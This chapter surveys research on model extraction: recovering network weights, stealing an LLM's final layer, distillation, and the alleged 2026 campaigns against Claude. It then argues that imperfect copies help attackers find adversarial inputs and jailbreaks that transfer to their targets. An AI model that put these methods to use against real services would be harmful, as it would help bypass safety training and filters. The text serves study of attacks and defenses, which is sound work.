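
### Solving for the weights of a small network

Jagielski and colleagues carried out direct recovery on image classifiers with a single hidden layer of neurons. The neurons were of the type described earlier, which replace negative numbers with zero and are known as ReLUs (rectified linear units). For an input $x$, such as the list of brightness values in a picture, each output score of such a network has the form

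$$f(x) = \sum_i c_i \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i) + d.$$

Here $w_i$ holds the weights going into neuron $i$, $b_i$ is its constant, $c_i$ is the weight going out of it, and $d$ is another constant. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the output is a linear function of the input. If the copier moves along a straight line through the space of inputs and plots the output, the graph consists of straight pieces joined at kinks, and one neuron switches at each kink.

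To find a kink, the copier measures the output and its slope at two points and calculates where the two straight lines would meet. Suppose the output is 1 at position 0 and rises by 2 per step, while at position 10 it is 6 and falls by 1 per step. The lines $1 + 2t$ and $16 - t$ meet at $t = 5$, at a height of 11. If the network returns 11 there, the interval contains one kink and the copier has located it. Any other value means there are more kinks, so the copier has to search a smaller interval.

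The change in slope at a kink reveals the neuron's weights. Suppose a neuron computes $\max(0,\; 3x_1 - x_2 + 1)$ and its outgoing weight is 2. When it is on, it adds 6 to the output's slope in the $x_1$ direction and −2 in the $x_2$ direction. When it is off, it adds nothing. The other neurons contribute the same amount on both sides, so they cancel out when the copier subtracts one side's slopes from the other's. That leaves 6 and −2, so the incoming weights are in the ratio 3 to −1. The copier doesn't need their absolute size, because rescaling a neuron's weights in the way described earlier leaves the outputs the same.

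The change in slope doesn't reveal on which side of the kink the neuron is active, because $\max(0, z)$ and $\max(0, -z)$ differ by $z$, which has no kink. Jagielski and colleagues resolved this by finding an input that makes $z$ zero for every neuron and then pushing one neuron at a time up or down. The output changes only if the push switches the neuron on. Once the first layer is known, the remaining unknowns $c_i$ and $d$ enter the formula linearly, so the copier can find them by least squares, the standard way to fit linear equations.

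Jagielski and colleagues tried this on classifiers for handwritten digits. For networks with 12,500 to 50,000 weights, the copy and the target agreed on all 10,000 test images. At 100,000 weights, they disagreed on two. The method took about 12 queries per weight, or 1.2 million for the network with 100,000 weights. Two good classifiers would agree on most images anyway because the task is easy, but the recovered first-layer weights also matched the originals to an average of 23 bits, which can't be explained by both networks being good at the task.

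Larger networks were harder to copy because about one slope measurement in 10,000 went wrong. A single wrong weight also gives the neuron a wrong constant, which affects every answer. Jagielski and colleagues therefore combined the two approaches. They kept the recovered first-layer weights, allowed a correction to the constants, and trained the rest on the target's answers. In their worst case, this raised agreement from 80% to 99.75%. For a network with 400,000 weights, agreement reached 99.31%.

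These figures are above the 93.4% ceiling that the same researchers gave for trained copies of their clothing classifier. The tasks were different, but there is good reason to expect a gap, because training depends partly on chance, while solving for the weights gives essentially the same solution every time.

The copier had generous access, however, since it could submit any input and see the raw output scores with 64-bit precision. Jagielski and colleagues also proved that for some networks, the number of queries needed to copy them grows exponentially with their width. These networks respond only to inputs in a tiny part of the input space, which the copier may never query. Trained networks don't usually look like this, but the proof rules out a method that is efficient on every network.

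Deeper networks are harder to copy because the copier controls the inputs of later layers only indirectly, and small errors in one layer grow in the next. Cryptographers have made steady progress on this since 2020. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) copied small networks, with four or six hidden layers of just 16 neurons each, while seeing only the final label, such as "dog" or "cat". The copies gave the same label as their targets on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs. By comparison, when Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of their clothing classifier, the copies agreed with it on only about 60% of random noise inputs.

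### The final layer of a commercial model

None of this carries over directly to a large language model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) lists the obstacles. The inputs are tokens, so an attacker can't change them by the tiny amounts needed to measure a slope. The models are also far larger, return numbers of limited precision, and contain attention and other components that the methods for ReLU networks can't handle. Carlini and colleagues therefore started with the final layer instead of the first.

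For each context $p$, a language model computes a list of $h$ numbers, $g(p)$, where $h$ is called the model's width. The final layer is a table of weights $W$ with one row for each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary and $h$ columns. It turns the list into one score, or *logit*, per token:

$$z = W g(p).$$

The model then converts the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary size $l$ is much larger than the width $h$. In the largest GPT-2, $l$ is 50,257 and $h$ is 1,600.

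The scores therefore can't vary freely. Suppose a model has three tokens and a width of two, and its final layer gives the tokens the scores $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_1 + g_2$. One context might produce (2, 1, 3) and another (0, 3, 3). Every other list of scores is a combination of these two, because the third score is always the sum of the first two. An outsider who has never seen $W$ can notice this and conclude that the width is two.

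To do the same with a real model, the outsider collects the scores for $n$ contexts and puts them side by side in a matrix $Q$. If $H$ is the matrix of the hidden lists $g(p_1), \dots, g(p_n)$, then

$$Q = W H, \qquad \operatorname{rank}(Q) \le h.$$

The *rank* is the largest number of columns of which none is a linear combination of the others. With more than $h$ contexts, it normally equals $h$. Rounding errors obscure the rank, so Carlini and colleagues used the singular value decomposition, $Q = U \Sigma V^\top$, which sorts the independent directions in the data by size. The sizes drop sharply after the real directions, where only rounding error remains, so the number of directions before the drop is the model's width.

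The decomposition also gives the layer itself, with one limitation. Restricted to the first $h$ directions, it satisfies

$$U \Sigma = W G$$

for some unknown $h \times h$ matrix $G$. The outputs can't reveal $G$ in full, because a model with final layer $WG$ and hidden lists $G^{-1} g(p)$ gives exactly the same scores. Most models scale the hidden list to a fixed length just before the final layer, which confines it to a sphere. As Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, explains, $W$ turns the sphere into an ellipsoid, and the shape of the ellipsoid narrows $G$ down to a rotation or reflection. Khilar did this for a toy model of width 64.

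Carlini and colleagues first checked the method on models whose weights were public. For the largest GPT-2, it gave a width of 1,599 instead of 1,600. For the smallest, it gave 757 instead of 768, but that model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

Commercial services did not return every token's score, but some showed the probabilities of the top few tokens and let users raise or lower the score of any token. An outsider could therefore raise a hidden token's score until it appeared among the top few, then calculate its original score. Carlini and colleagues tried this on five of OpenAI's models, with the company's permission, and OpenAI confirmed that all five widths they found were correct.

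| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The result was very precise but covered little of the model. In the largest GPT-2, the final layer has about 80 million weights, or 5% of the total. It can't predict tokens without the layers below, so fidelity doesn't apply to it. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they saw no obvious way to extract more than one layer and no immediate practical consequences of having it. The layer is more useful when a developer has put a private final layer on a public model, because the outsider can download everything else. They credit this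 case to earlier work.

Khilar argues that a better technique would not remove the obstacle below the final layer. In one toy model, the inputs used only 8 of 64 possible directions, so 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one table could change without affecting any output, and no number of queries could determine them. This is a good reason to give up on recovering the exact weights, but not on making a copy, because a copy can use any value for a weight that never affects the output.

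### What direct recovery could do by late 2026

Services have largely removed the features that Carlini and colleagues relied on. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) assumed that a service reveals only the probability of the token it picked. They repeated a set of unusual prompts until many of the same tokens had appeared in response to every prompt, then used those tokens' probabilities to fill in a smaller version of the matrix $Q$. They also timed how long a model took to start answering, since deeper models take longer.

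Ellis and colleagues' estimates of the width were off by 23% on average across 32 open models, and exactly right for four of them. Given a good estimate of the width, their estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53% for models with at least 3 billion weights. For models of about that size, the method needed more than 200 billion tokens of queries and answers. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost more than $200,000 for a rough estimate of the width, which cost between $1 and $800 to find exactly in 2024. They also mention a much simpler approach, which estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it gets right.

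Theoretical work has moved beyond the final layer. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies how to recover the weights of attention, the part of a transformer that brings in information from earlier positions. Its impact statement describes the setting as somewhat simplified and without immediate implications. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) states that the number of queries needed for attention with a single "head", or set of such weights, grows with the square of the width. Real transformers use many heads, which are harder to separate.

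In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, Zheng, Chen and Dong (December 2026) recovered a complete transformer block, the unit that a language model stacks dozens of times. The largest block they recovered had eight heads and just over a million weights. With 64-bit arithmetic, the copy's outputs differed from the target's by at most about two parts in $10^{15}$. In the least precise 16-bit format they tried, the difference was up to 0.8%. They needed fewer than one query for every two weights, which is possible because each answer from the largest block was a list of 256 numbers.

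This is the closest that direct recovery has come to a language model, but it is not a copy of a production model. The blocks were artificial and used no information about word order. The copier knew the architecture, could feed in any list of numbers and saw the block's output directly. Users of a commercial model instead send tokens to the bottom of the stack and see tokens come out of the top. Zheng and colleagues describe a method from the month before that handles several layers, but only in small artificial models, with very high-precision arithmetic and access to the final internal numbers at every position.

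### Training on the answers

Learning-based extraction avoids these difficulties because it trains a model only to give the same answers as the target, not to match its internals. For a language model, the copier almost always starts from an existing open model, which is much cheaper than training one from scratch.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of this on chat assistants. It trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. The copies learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style but often got the facts wrong. Human raters judged about 70% of their answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. On tests of knowledge and reasoning that the training examples didn't cover, however, the copies closed little or none of the gap between the original open models and ChatGPT. Training on answers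 for one narrow task worked better, and so did starting from a stronger open model.

That result depended on the weak open models of 2023, so it is not necessarily a permanent limit. In *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) could start from Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, and they tried to copy GPT-3.5-turbo using fewer than 100 queries per task.

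Unlike plain imitation, the LoRD method also trains the copy on its own drafts. The copy writes two answers to a prompt, and a training step then moves it towards the target's answer. The draft that this step makes more likely counts as the better one, and the copy learns to prefer it. This is meant to resemble the way developers train assistants on people's preferences, without needing people to state any.

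Liang and colleagues report high "fidelity", but they define the word differently from Jagielski and colleagues. If $M$ scores an answer against a reference answer $y$ written by people, their fidelity is

$$F = \frac{\sum M(\text{copy's answer},\, y)}{\sum M(\text{target's answer},\, y)}.$$

This is a ratio of two task scores, and it doesn't compare the copy's answers with the target's. It also depends heavily on the choice of $M$. A test of translation from Czech with 16 queries used BLEU-4, which counts shared runs of up to four words, and BERTScore, which compares meaning.

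| Model | BLEU-4 | Ratio to target | BERTScore | Ratio to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (target) | 0.313 | 100% | 0.957 | 100% |
| Llama 3 before extraction | 0.105 | 34% | 0.868 | 91% |
| After plain imitation | 0.245 | 78% | 0.899 | 94% |
| After LoRD | 0.249 | 80% | 0.906 | 95% |

By BERTScore, Llama 3 already had a "fidelity" of 91% before it had seen any of the target's answers. Fidelity here is the ratio of a model's score to the target's, so it can exceed 100%. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, one of the comparison models scored 46.3% and the target 41.4%, which would be a fidelity of 112%. The results are good evidence that a small model can come close to a large one on a narrow task, but we can't tell much from them about whether it makes the same mistakes.

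Sixteen examples are too few to teach a model Czech, so Llama 3 must have known a good deal of Czech already. The examples probably showed it mainly what kind of output to produce.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, measured task accuracy and closeness to the target separately. They tested six extraction methods, each starting from the same 8-billion-weight model, with a budget of 1,000 queries to the same target, the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3. They averaged accuracy over six benchmarks. To measure closeness, they compared the copy's answers to open-ended prompts with the target's, using a version of BERTScore rescaled so that unrelated texts score about 0 and identical ones score 1.

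| Method | What the copy learns from | Accuracy | Similarity to target's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | Pairs of answers, with the target's preferred to its own | 61.1% | 0.338 |
| SeqKD | The target's full answers | 61.1% | 0.337 |
| Model Leeching | Only the solution, taken out of the target's answer | 61.1% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | Full answers, including to follow-up questions | 59.1% | 0.349 |
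| LoRD | Its own drafts, compared with the target's help | 57.4% | 0.289 |
| GAD | A second model that tries to tell its answers from the target's | 55.8% | 0.148 |

Model Leeching tied with two other methods in accuracy, but its answers had almost no resemblance to the target's. It discards the target's wording before training, so the copy learns to solve the problems without learning to answer like the target. QEDKS came closest to the target but was only fourth in accuracy. These differences are visible because Liu and colleagues reported more than one score.

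BERTScore is a rough measure of fidelity. It compares the meaning and wording of two texts, so a copy can score well with a fluent answer that gets one crucial fact wrong. Since the starting model was also a Llama, trained by the same developer, much of the copy's accuracy and some of its resemblance to the target probably existed before the first query.

Sending more queries didn't reliably help. When Liu and colleagues raised the budget from 100 to 10,000 queries, SeqKD's accuracy stayed about the same, and its similarity to the target fell sharply at the top of that range. Ten thousand answers contain at least as much information about the target as any hundred of them, so the training probably caused these results. Claims that extraction has reached its limit at some number of queries therefore deserve caution.

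### The distillation campaigns of 2026

If accusations made in 2026 are right, companies have extracted models on a far larger scale than researchers have. In February, Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese developers had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said the companies mainly targeted Claude's abilities in reasoning, coding and using software tools.

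In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They accused more companies than Anthropic did, but of the same practice of training on a stronger model's outputs.

In talks in July, two months before that accusation, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. It is standard, and it isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their outputs to build competing models. Accounts differ on how much it has helped Chinese developers. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters (2026) quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people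 familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

We can't tell from the published numbers which of these views is right. If exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, 16 million of them would total 32 billion tokens. That is a small fraction of the trillions in a large model's pretraining data, so distillation on that scale can't have replaced pretraining. But developers use much smaller datasets to turn a pretrained model into a capable assistant, and 32 billion tokens would be a lot for that purpose. Measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers, which only the companies themselves could do.

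These campaigns probably did not aim at fidelity. A company that wants a better coding model has no reason to copy Claude's mistakes. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. Such grades can be used as rewards to train a model on its own answers, so it doesn't have to imitate Claude's. Anthropic also reported that DeepSeek asked Claude for censorship-safe replies to politically sensitive questions, which suggests that DeepSeek wanted its model to behave differently from Claude on those topics.

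Some fidelity may result anyway, since a model trained on millions of answers will pick up habits and errors that show in them. The number of exchanges and the list of capabilities don't measure that fidelity. The campaigns are evidence of large-scale capability extraction, but not that extraction yields faithful copies.

### How much the copier already had

The 16 Czech sentences raise a more general doubt about learning-based extraction. A copy's performance may come mostly from the copier's own model and data, and rather little from the target. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) tested this with two classifiers. One sorted the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and the other judged whether the first sentence in each pair from the MNLI dataset supports or contradicts the second.

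The copier had some of the target's training inputs without the correct labels, and used the target's answers as labels instead. On CIFAR-10, the copy reached 79.2% accuracy with 10% of the training inputs and 92.1% with half of them, compared with 95.5% for the target. On MNLI, the copy reached 77.9% and 81.9% with the same shares, compared with 83.6% for the target.

Shafran and colleagues then varied the source of the labels. They trained one copy on the target's full list of probabilities for each input, another on only its top answer, and a third on the correct labels from the original dataset, without querying the target. All three learned at about the same speed and were about equally accurate. The target was what the researchers call a "labeling oracle", providing almost nothing that a competent human annotator couldn't have provided.

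Other data could partly make up for a lack of suitable inputs. A copier with 1% of the CIFAR-10 images gained up to 50% in accuracy by also querying the target with unrelated pictures, while one with half of the images gained at most 1.4%. Shafran and colleagues suspected that the unrelated pictures helped only because the target's answers to them happened to reflect how it treated familiar ones. When they altered the target to give uninformative answers to unfamiliar inputs, much of the benefit disappeared. Some copiers then did no better than without the extra queries, or did worse.

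A copier without suitable data can still succeed by sending an enormous number of artificial queries, but this can easily cost more than training a model. One such method took 20 million queries for CIFAR-10. Shafran and colleagues estimated that a commercial service would label all 60,000 images in the dataset for $2,000 to $2,400, so the artificial queries would be worthwhile only if each cost less than about a hundredth of a cent.

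Earlier experiments by Jagielski and colleagues point to the same conclusion. Their CIFAR-10 copy had a fidelity of 53.6% when trained on only 250 answers. When the copy also learned from the rest of the training images, which the copier already had, fidelity rose to 88.8% without any more labels or queries to the target. Shafran and colleagues didn't measure fidelity.

If this holds generally, much of what is called successful extraction is replication. The copier gathers data like the developer's, chooses a similar architecture or downloads a pretrained model, and uses the target model's answers in place of paid annotators' labels. The Berkeley team that copied Google Translate worked this way, which may be why MITRE had trouble deciding what to call it.

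The argument is weaker for today's language models than for image classifiers. Almost anyone can supply the one-word label for a photograph of a cat, but the label for a hard programming task may be several pages of working code and reasoning, which few people can write. Shafran and colleagues accept that querying the target may be worthwhile where labels are expensive, and give medical data as an example. The companies that Anthropic accused may have used Claude as a labeler, but for labels they couldn't easily have bought elsewhere.

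The argument also doesn't cover a copier who wants to reproduce the target's mistakes. Correct labels are as good as the target's if the aim is accuracy, but they don't show where the target goes wrong. Only the target's answers can show that, though the gain in overall agreement may be small. Jagielski and colleagues gained 1.1 percentage points by querying the classifier trained on Instagram pictures. Shafran and colleagues also left out direct recovery, in which the copier solves for the weights. This method needs no photographs or sentences like the developer's, but so far it has recovered only small networks or small parts of large ones.

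## Why a lower-fidelity copy is useful for reconnaissance

Neither replication nor extraction has yet given an outsider a near-perfect copy of a large language model. For someone planning an attack, that may not matter much, because the copy only has to suggest things to try on the target. This is probably what MITRE meant in 2020 by suggesting that a lower-fidelity copy could serve for reconnaissance. MITRE didn't spell out the argument, but it seems to rest on four premises:

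1. A copy exposes internals that the target's developer keeps hidden.
2. Its owner can test it without limit, and the developer can't log the tests.
3. Some of what the owner finds *transfers*, meaning that it also holds for the target.
4. The owner can check on the target, at little cost, whether a finding transfers.

If all four are true, the copy can be wrong about the target most of the time and still be useful. The attacker tries each finding on the target and keeps the ones that work.

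### What a copy offers that an API doesn't

Suppose an attacker wants to make a translation system mistranslate a 20-token sentence by changing one token. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 600,000 possible changes, and an attacker who can only send queries has little idea which to try first. An attacker with a copy's weights can calculate a *gradient*, which estimates in one calculation how far each change would push the output towards the mistake. The estimates are rough, so the attacker then runs the most promising changes through the copy to see which ones work.

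All of this happens on the attacker's own machines, and MITRE warns in ATLAS that such offline preparation is difficult to mitigate.

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) complain in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that academic papers on attacks usually skip the preparation. The papers assume free access to the target, although an attacker on a real service would first have to send many queries that look quite unlike normal use. This is a good reason for an attacker to experiment on a copy. Replication has an advantage over extraction here, whatever the replica's fidelity, because a replicator sends the target no queries, while an extractor may have to send thousands or millions before there is any copy to experiment on.

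A copy of the model may still leave out what the attacker most needs to know. Eykholt and colleagues examine a published attack on a hospital system that flags suspicious access to patient records. The attacker, a doctor or nurse, makes extra requests as cover for an illicit one. Choosing them well requires knowing what other staff have been looking at, about 82,500 requests a week, and even a perfect copy of the detector would not provide that information. When the attacker knew only 30% of these requests, the success rate for the cover requests fell from 100% to 25%. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a real doctor would see about 140 requests a week, far less than 30%.

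### How many findings an attacker needs

If each finding transfers with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ findings works on the target is $1 - (1-p)^n$. To bring this to at least 95%, the attacker needs

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

If one finding in twenty transfers, $p$ is 0.05 and the right-hand side is 58.4, so the attacker needs 59 checks. For small $p$, the number of checks is close to $3/p$. Even if only one finding in a hundred transferred, 299 checks would be enough, and a program can send that many queries in minutes.

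It is optimistic to assume that the findings are independent, because findings from one copy often exploit the same weakness and so tend to succeed or fail together. If the 59 findings fell into six groups, and each group transferred or failed as a whole, the chance of at least one success would be only $1 - 0.95^6$, about 26%. Varied findings are therefore more useful than a larger number of similar ones.

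The attacker also has to be able to make all 59 checks. If the service closed the account after ten suspicious queries, the chance of at least one success would be 40%. The formula also applies only when any success will do, as for a spammer who wants some message to get through. Someone who needs one particular message to get through at the first attempt has a 5% chance.

Finally, the attacker must be able to recognize a success. This is easy when a service mistranslates a sentence, but much harder when the finding is a guess about the target's private training data.

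### Three copies made from the target's outputs

MITRE's example of reconnaissance was the attack on Proofpoint's email filter. The filter wrote its scores into the headers of the emails it processed. Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, describe collecting scored emails and using them to create a "copy-cat model". According to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, a repost of MITRE's later account, the copy was a neural network that took each email as a "bag of words", a count of the words without their order. It learned to predict one of the filter's scores, which generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher scores for safer emails. Pearce and Landers used the copy to find words that raised or lowered this score, then wrote emails that the real filter scored as safer.

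The copy can't have matched Proofpoint's filter in every detail. It would give the same score to two emails with the same words in a different order, even if Proofpoint's filter scored them differently. This didn't matter, because the attackers only wanted to know which words counted for or against a message.

Nobody has published a figure for how often the copy agreed with the filter or how many emails got through. According to NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the entry in the US government's database of software flaws, an attacker could craft emails that "receive preferable scores", but a better score doesn't guarantee delivery. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw's severity as low (3.7 out of 10).

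In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) copied the English-to-German services of Google, Bing and Systran. For each copy, they submitted about 4.5 million English sentences and trained a model on the translations. They estimated that the data cost as little as $10.

Wallace and colleagues measured quality with BLEU, which scores how many runs of words a translation shares with a reference translation, here on a scale from 0 to 100. On news text, all three copies scored within 0.6 points of the originals. To measure fidelity, they used the original service's translation as the reference, and the copies scored between 65.6 and 69.0. In a smaller experiment on German-to-English translation, two models that differed only in their random seeds scored 62.1 against each other. The languages and data were different, so the comparison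 is rough, but the copies may have been as close to their targets as a second training run would have been.

Wallace and colleagues then used the copies' gradients to look for inputs that caused errors. In one test, they tried to turn a word in the translation into its opposite by making small changes to the input sentence. In the other, they garbled the input as much as they could without changing the translation, so that a service would turn nonsense into a fluent sentence. The transfer columns show what share of the inputs that worked on the copy also worked on the real service.

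| Service | Opposite word: success on copy | Opposite word: transfer | Nonsense: success on copy | Nonsense: transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 87.5% | 22.0% | 88.0% | 17.5% |
| Bing | 79.5% | 12.0% | 90.5% | 14.5% |
| Systran | 77.0% | 23.0% | 91.0% | 11.0% |

Most findings failed on the real services, but even at the lowest success rate, 11%, an attacker would need only 26 independent findings for a 95% chance that at least one works.

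Wallace and colleagues found phrases that disrupted the translation of almost any sentence. Adding one phrase made Systran's translation almost unrelated to its translation of the original sentence. The two overlapped by 5.5 BLEU, compared with about 60 when random tokens were added instead. Another phrase made Bing leave out the end of the text in 76 of 100 tests.

In *Model Leeching*, Birch, Hackett and colleagues collected about 83,000 usable answers to reading-comprehension questions from ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo, for $50, and trained a much smaller model on them. This copy's answers matched ChatGPT's 73% of the time. The researchers then used the copy to improve a known attack, which adds a false but fluent sentence to the passage to make the model answer the question wrongly. The original attack succeeded against ChatGPT 26% of the time. They generated a wider range of false sentences and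 sent ChatGPT the ones that worked best on the copy, which raised the success rate by 11%.

The paper doesn't make clear whether the 11% increase is in percentage points. If it is, the rate rose from 26% to 37%. Otherwise, it rose to about 29%. Part of the increase may also have had little to do with the copy's resemblance to ChatGPT, since examples that fool one model tend to be hard questions that other models also get wrong.

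All three teams trained their copies on the target's outputs, so their results are good evidence that an imperfect copy can reveal weaknesses in its target, but weaker evidence that a replica can do the same.

### Models that never saw the target's answers

Wallace and colleagues tested this for Google Translate by training another model on the same English sentences, but with human translations in place of Google's. Inputs designed on this model worked on Google Translate 8.8% of the time, about half as often as inputs designed on the copy.

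At a success rate of 8.8%, an attacker needs 33 independent findings for a 95% chance of at least one success. At 17.5%, the copy's rate for nonsense inputs, the attacker needs 16. Using Google's answers would have reduced the number of checks by 17, but collecting them took about 4.5 million queries. An attacker who wanted only one working example would have sent far fewer queries by skipping the extraction.

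The gap was wider in a test on models that Wallace and colleagues had trained themselves. Nonsense inputs transferred from a copy to its target 38% of the time, compared with 11.5% between two models trained on separate halves of one dataset. The second pair is close to replication, because the models had similar designs and data but neither had learned from the other's answers. Wallace and colleagues call the 11.5% a very rough baseline.

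One of MITRE's 2020 case studies illustrates its suggestion better than the Proofpoint case does. A MITRE team that tests systems by attacking them built a proxy for a commercial face-identification service from open data, then used it to design a physical patch. The patch made the real service misidentify a face in the way the team had chosen. MITRE published no figures on the proxy's fidelity or the number of attempts.

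Birch and colleagues could have run a similar test but didn't. Alongside their copies, they trained models on human answers to the same questions, and these models agreed with ChatGPT up to about 10 points less often. They attacked one of these models too but didn't try the resulting examples on ChatGPT, so we don't know whether the $50 worth of ChatGPT's answers made the attack any better than human answers would have.

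More recent studies have found anything from almost complete transfer to none. *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) studies models that find program code to match a description. Changes designed on one model raised the match score on other models in over 95% of cases, including on closed systems and on models with different tokenizers. Any increase counted, so this was an easier test than making a translation service produce a chosen mistake.

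In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025), the attacker tampers with a target's training data and uses a proxy to decide which examples to alter. The choices transferred well among three transformer models, BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, and generally less well from an LSTM, an older architecture. DistilBERT's developers trained it to imitate BERT, so those two are not independent. The LSTM result suggests that knowing the target's architecture helps a replicator.

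Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, tested 16 open models that accept both text and images. Using two models at a time, they designed a string of text that made both comply with harmful requests, then tried it on the other 14. The same string could succeed on every request with one model and on none with another. Strings seemed to transfer better between models built on the same language model. So an attacker can't assume a success rate of one in twenty, or any other rate, before checking some findings on the actual target.

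### Why findings about internals don't transfer

Gupta and colleagues also explain why a copy's internals can mislead even when its outputs are right. Suppose a model turns an input $x$ into a list of $H$ internal numbers, $\phi(x)$, and computes its output as $w \cdot \phi(x)$. A second model stores a rotated version of the same list and makes up for this in its final weights:

$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{\top} w.$$

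The two rotations cancel, so the models are functionally equivalent in the strict sense, meaning they give the same output for every input. Any change to the input therefore has the same effect on both.

Now suppose an attacker adds a small list of numbers $\delta$ to the internal list of each model. The first model's output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$. If $\delta$ is the most damaging change of its length for the first model and $Q$ is a random rotation, the second model's output is as likely to move in the opposite direction as in the same one. The average size of its change, relative to the first model's, is about

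$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}.$$

With 1,600 internal numbers, the width of the largest GPT-2, this is about 2%.

Experiments with real models gave a similar result. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers differing only in random seed. Altered images that fooled some of the classifiers fooled the others about as often or slightly less, but alterations to some classifiers' internal numbers mostly failed on the others. Attacks on language models also mostly failed to transfer when the researchers fed in optimized internal numbers instead of tokens.

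Differences between the copy's internals and the target's matter little for reconnaissance, because an attacker who reaches the target through an API can't alter its internals anyway. The attacker needs the copy's internals only to calculate gradients, and inputs found with those gradients can also work on the target. But findings about how the copy's neurons work may not apply to the target.

### The case for high fidelity

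In their CleverHans post, Matthew Jagielski and Nicolas Papernot argue that reconnaissance is the purpose that requires high fidelity. A thief who wants to stop paying for an API needs a model that does the same job, and is happy if it makes fewer mistakes. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants to learn how one particular model behaves, including its mistakes.

Jagielski and colleagues give three reasons why a more faithful copy is more useful to an attacker. More of the misleading inputs designed on the copy will also fool the target. Guessing whether a record was in the training data works better if the copy closely reproduces the target's confidence. And a functionally equivalent copy lets an attacker examine whether the model's internals encode things it was not meant to learn, such as a person's identity in a model that only estimates age.

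The rotation example weakens the last of these reasons, because equivalent models can have different internals. That reason still holds when an attacker has recovered a network's weights directly, as Jagielski and colleagues did with small networks, because their method recovers the actual neurons, apart from their order and scale.

In their clothing experiment, copies agreed far less often on altered images than on ordinary ones, and the altered images are the ones that matter to an attacker who designs misleading inputs. The researchers also concluded from the experiment that training can't produce a high-fidelity copy. If they are right about this and about what reconnaissance requires, a replica would be nearly useless for it.

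A more faithful copy is clearly better, but a less faithful one is still useful. In Wallace and colleagues' experiments, learning from the target's answers raised the transfer rate from 8.8% to about twice that in one comparison and from 11.5% to 38% in the other. Even at 8.8%, an attacker who can check a few dozen candidates against the target can expect a few to work.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied the link between similarity and transfer on a larger scale. They tested 20 open models from three developers, with 0.5 to 70 billion weights, on 10,329 *jailbreaks*, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. For every pair of models, they measured how well a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. They also measured how similar the two models' internal representations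 were, by checking whether harmless prompts that were close together in one model were also close together in the other.

When two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one always predicted its success on the other well. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer. On this evidence, similarity is enough for transfer but isn't necessary. However, the jailbreaks came from an existing collection, and some may work well on models in general.

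Angell and colleagues then made models more similar on purpose by training one model on another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. After this training, jailbreaks designed on the first model worked better on the second. This is better evidence that similarity causes transfer, and it supports Jagielski and Papernot's view that fidelity helps.

Whether an attacker needs a high-fidelity copy depends mostly on the kind of weakness they are looking for. Models trained on similar data for the same task learn similar relations between inputs and outputs, so they share many faults. An attacker can find these faults in a replica even if its answers often differ from the target's. In the jailbreak experiment by Chang and colleagues, the prompts that worked best on one model worked nearly as often on a model from another training run.

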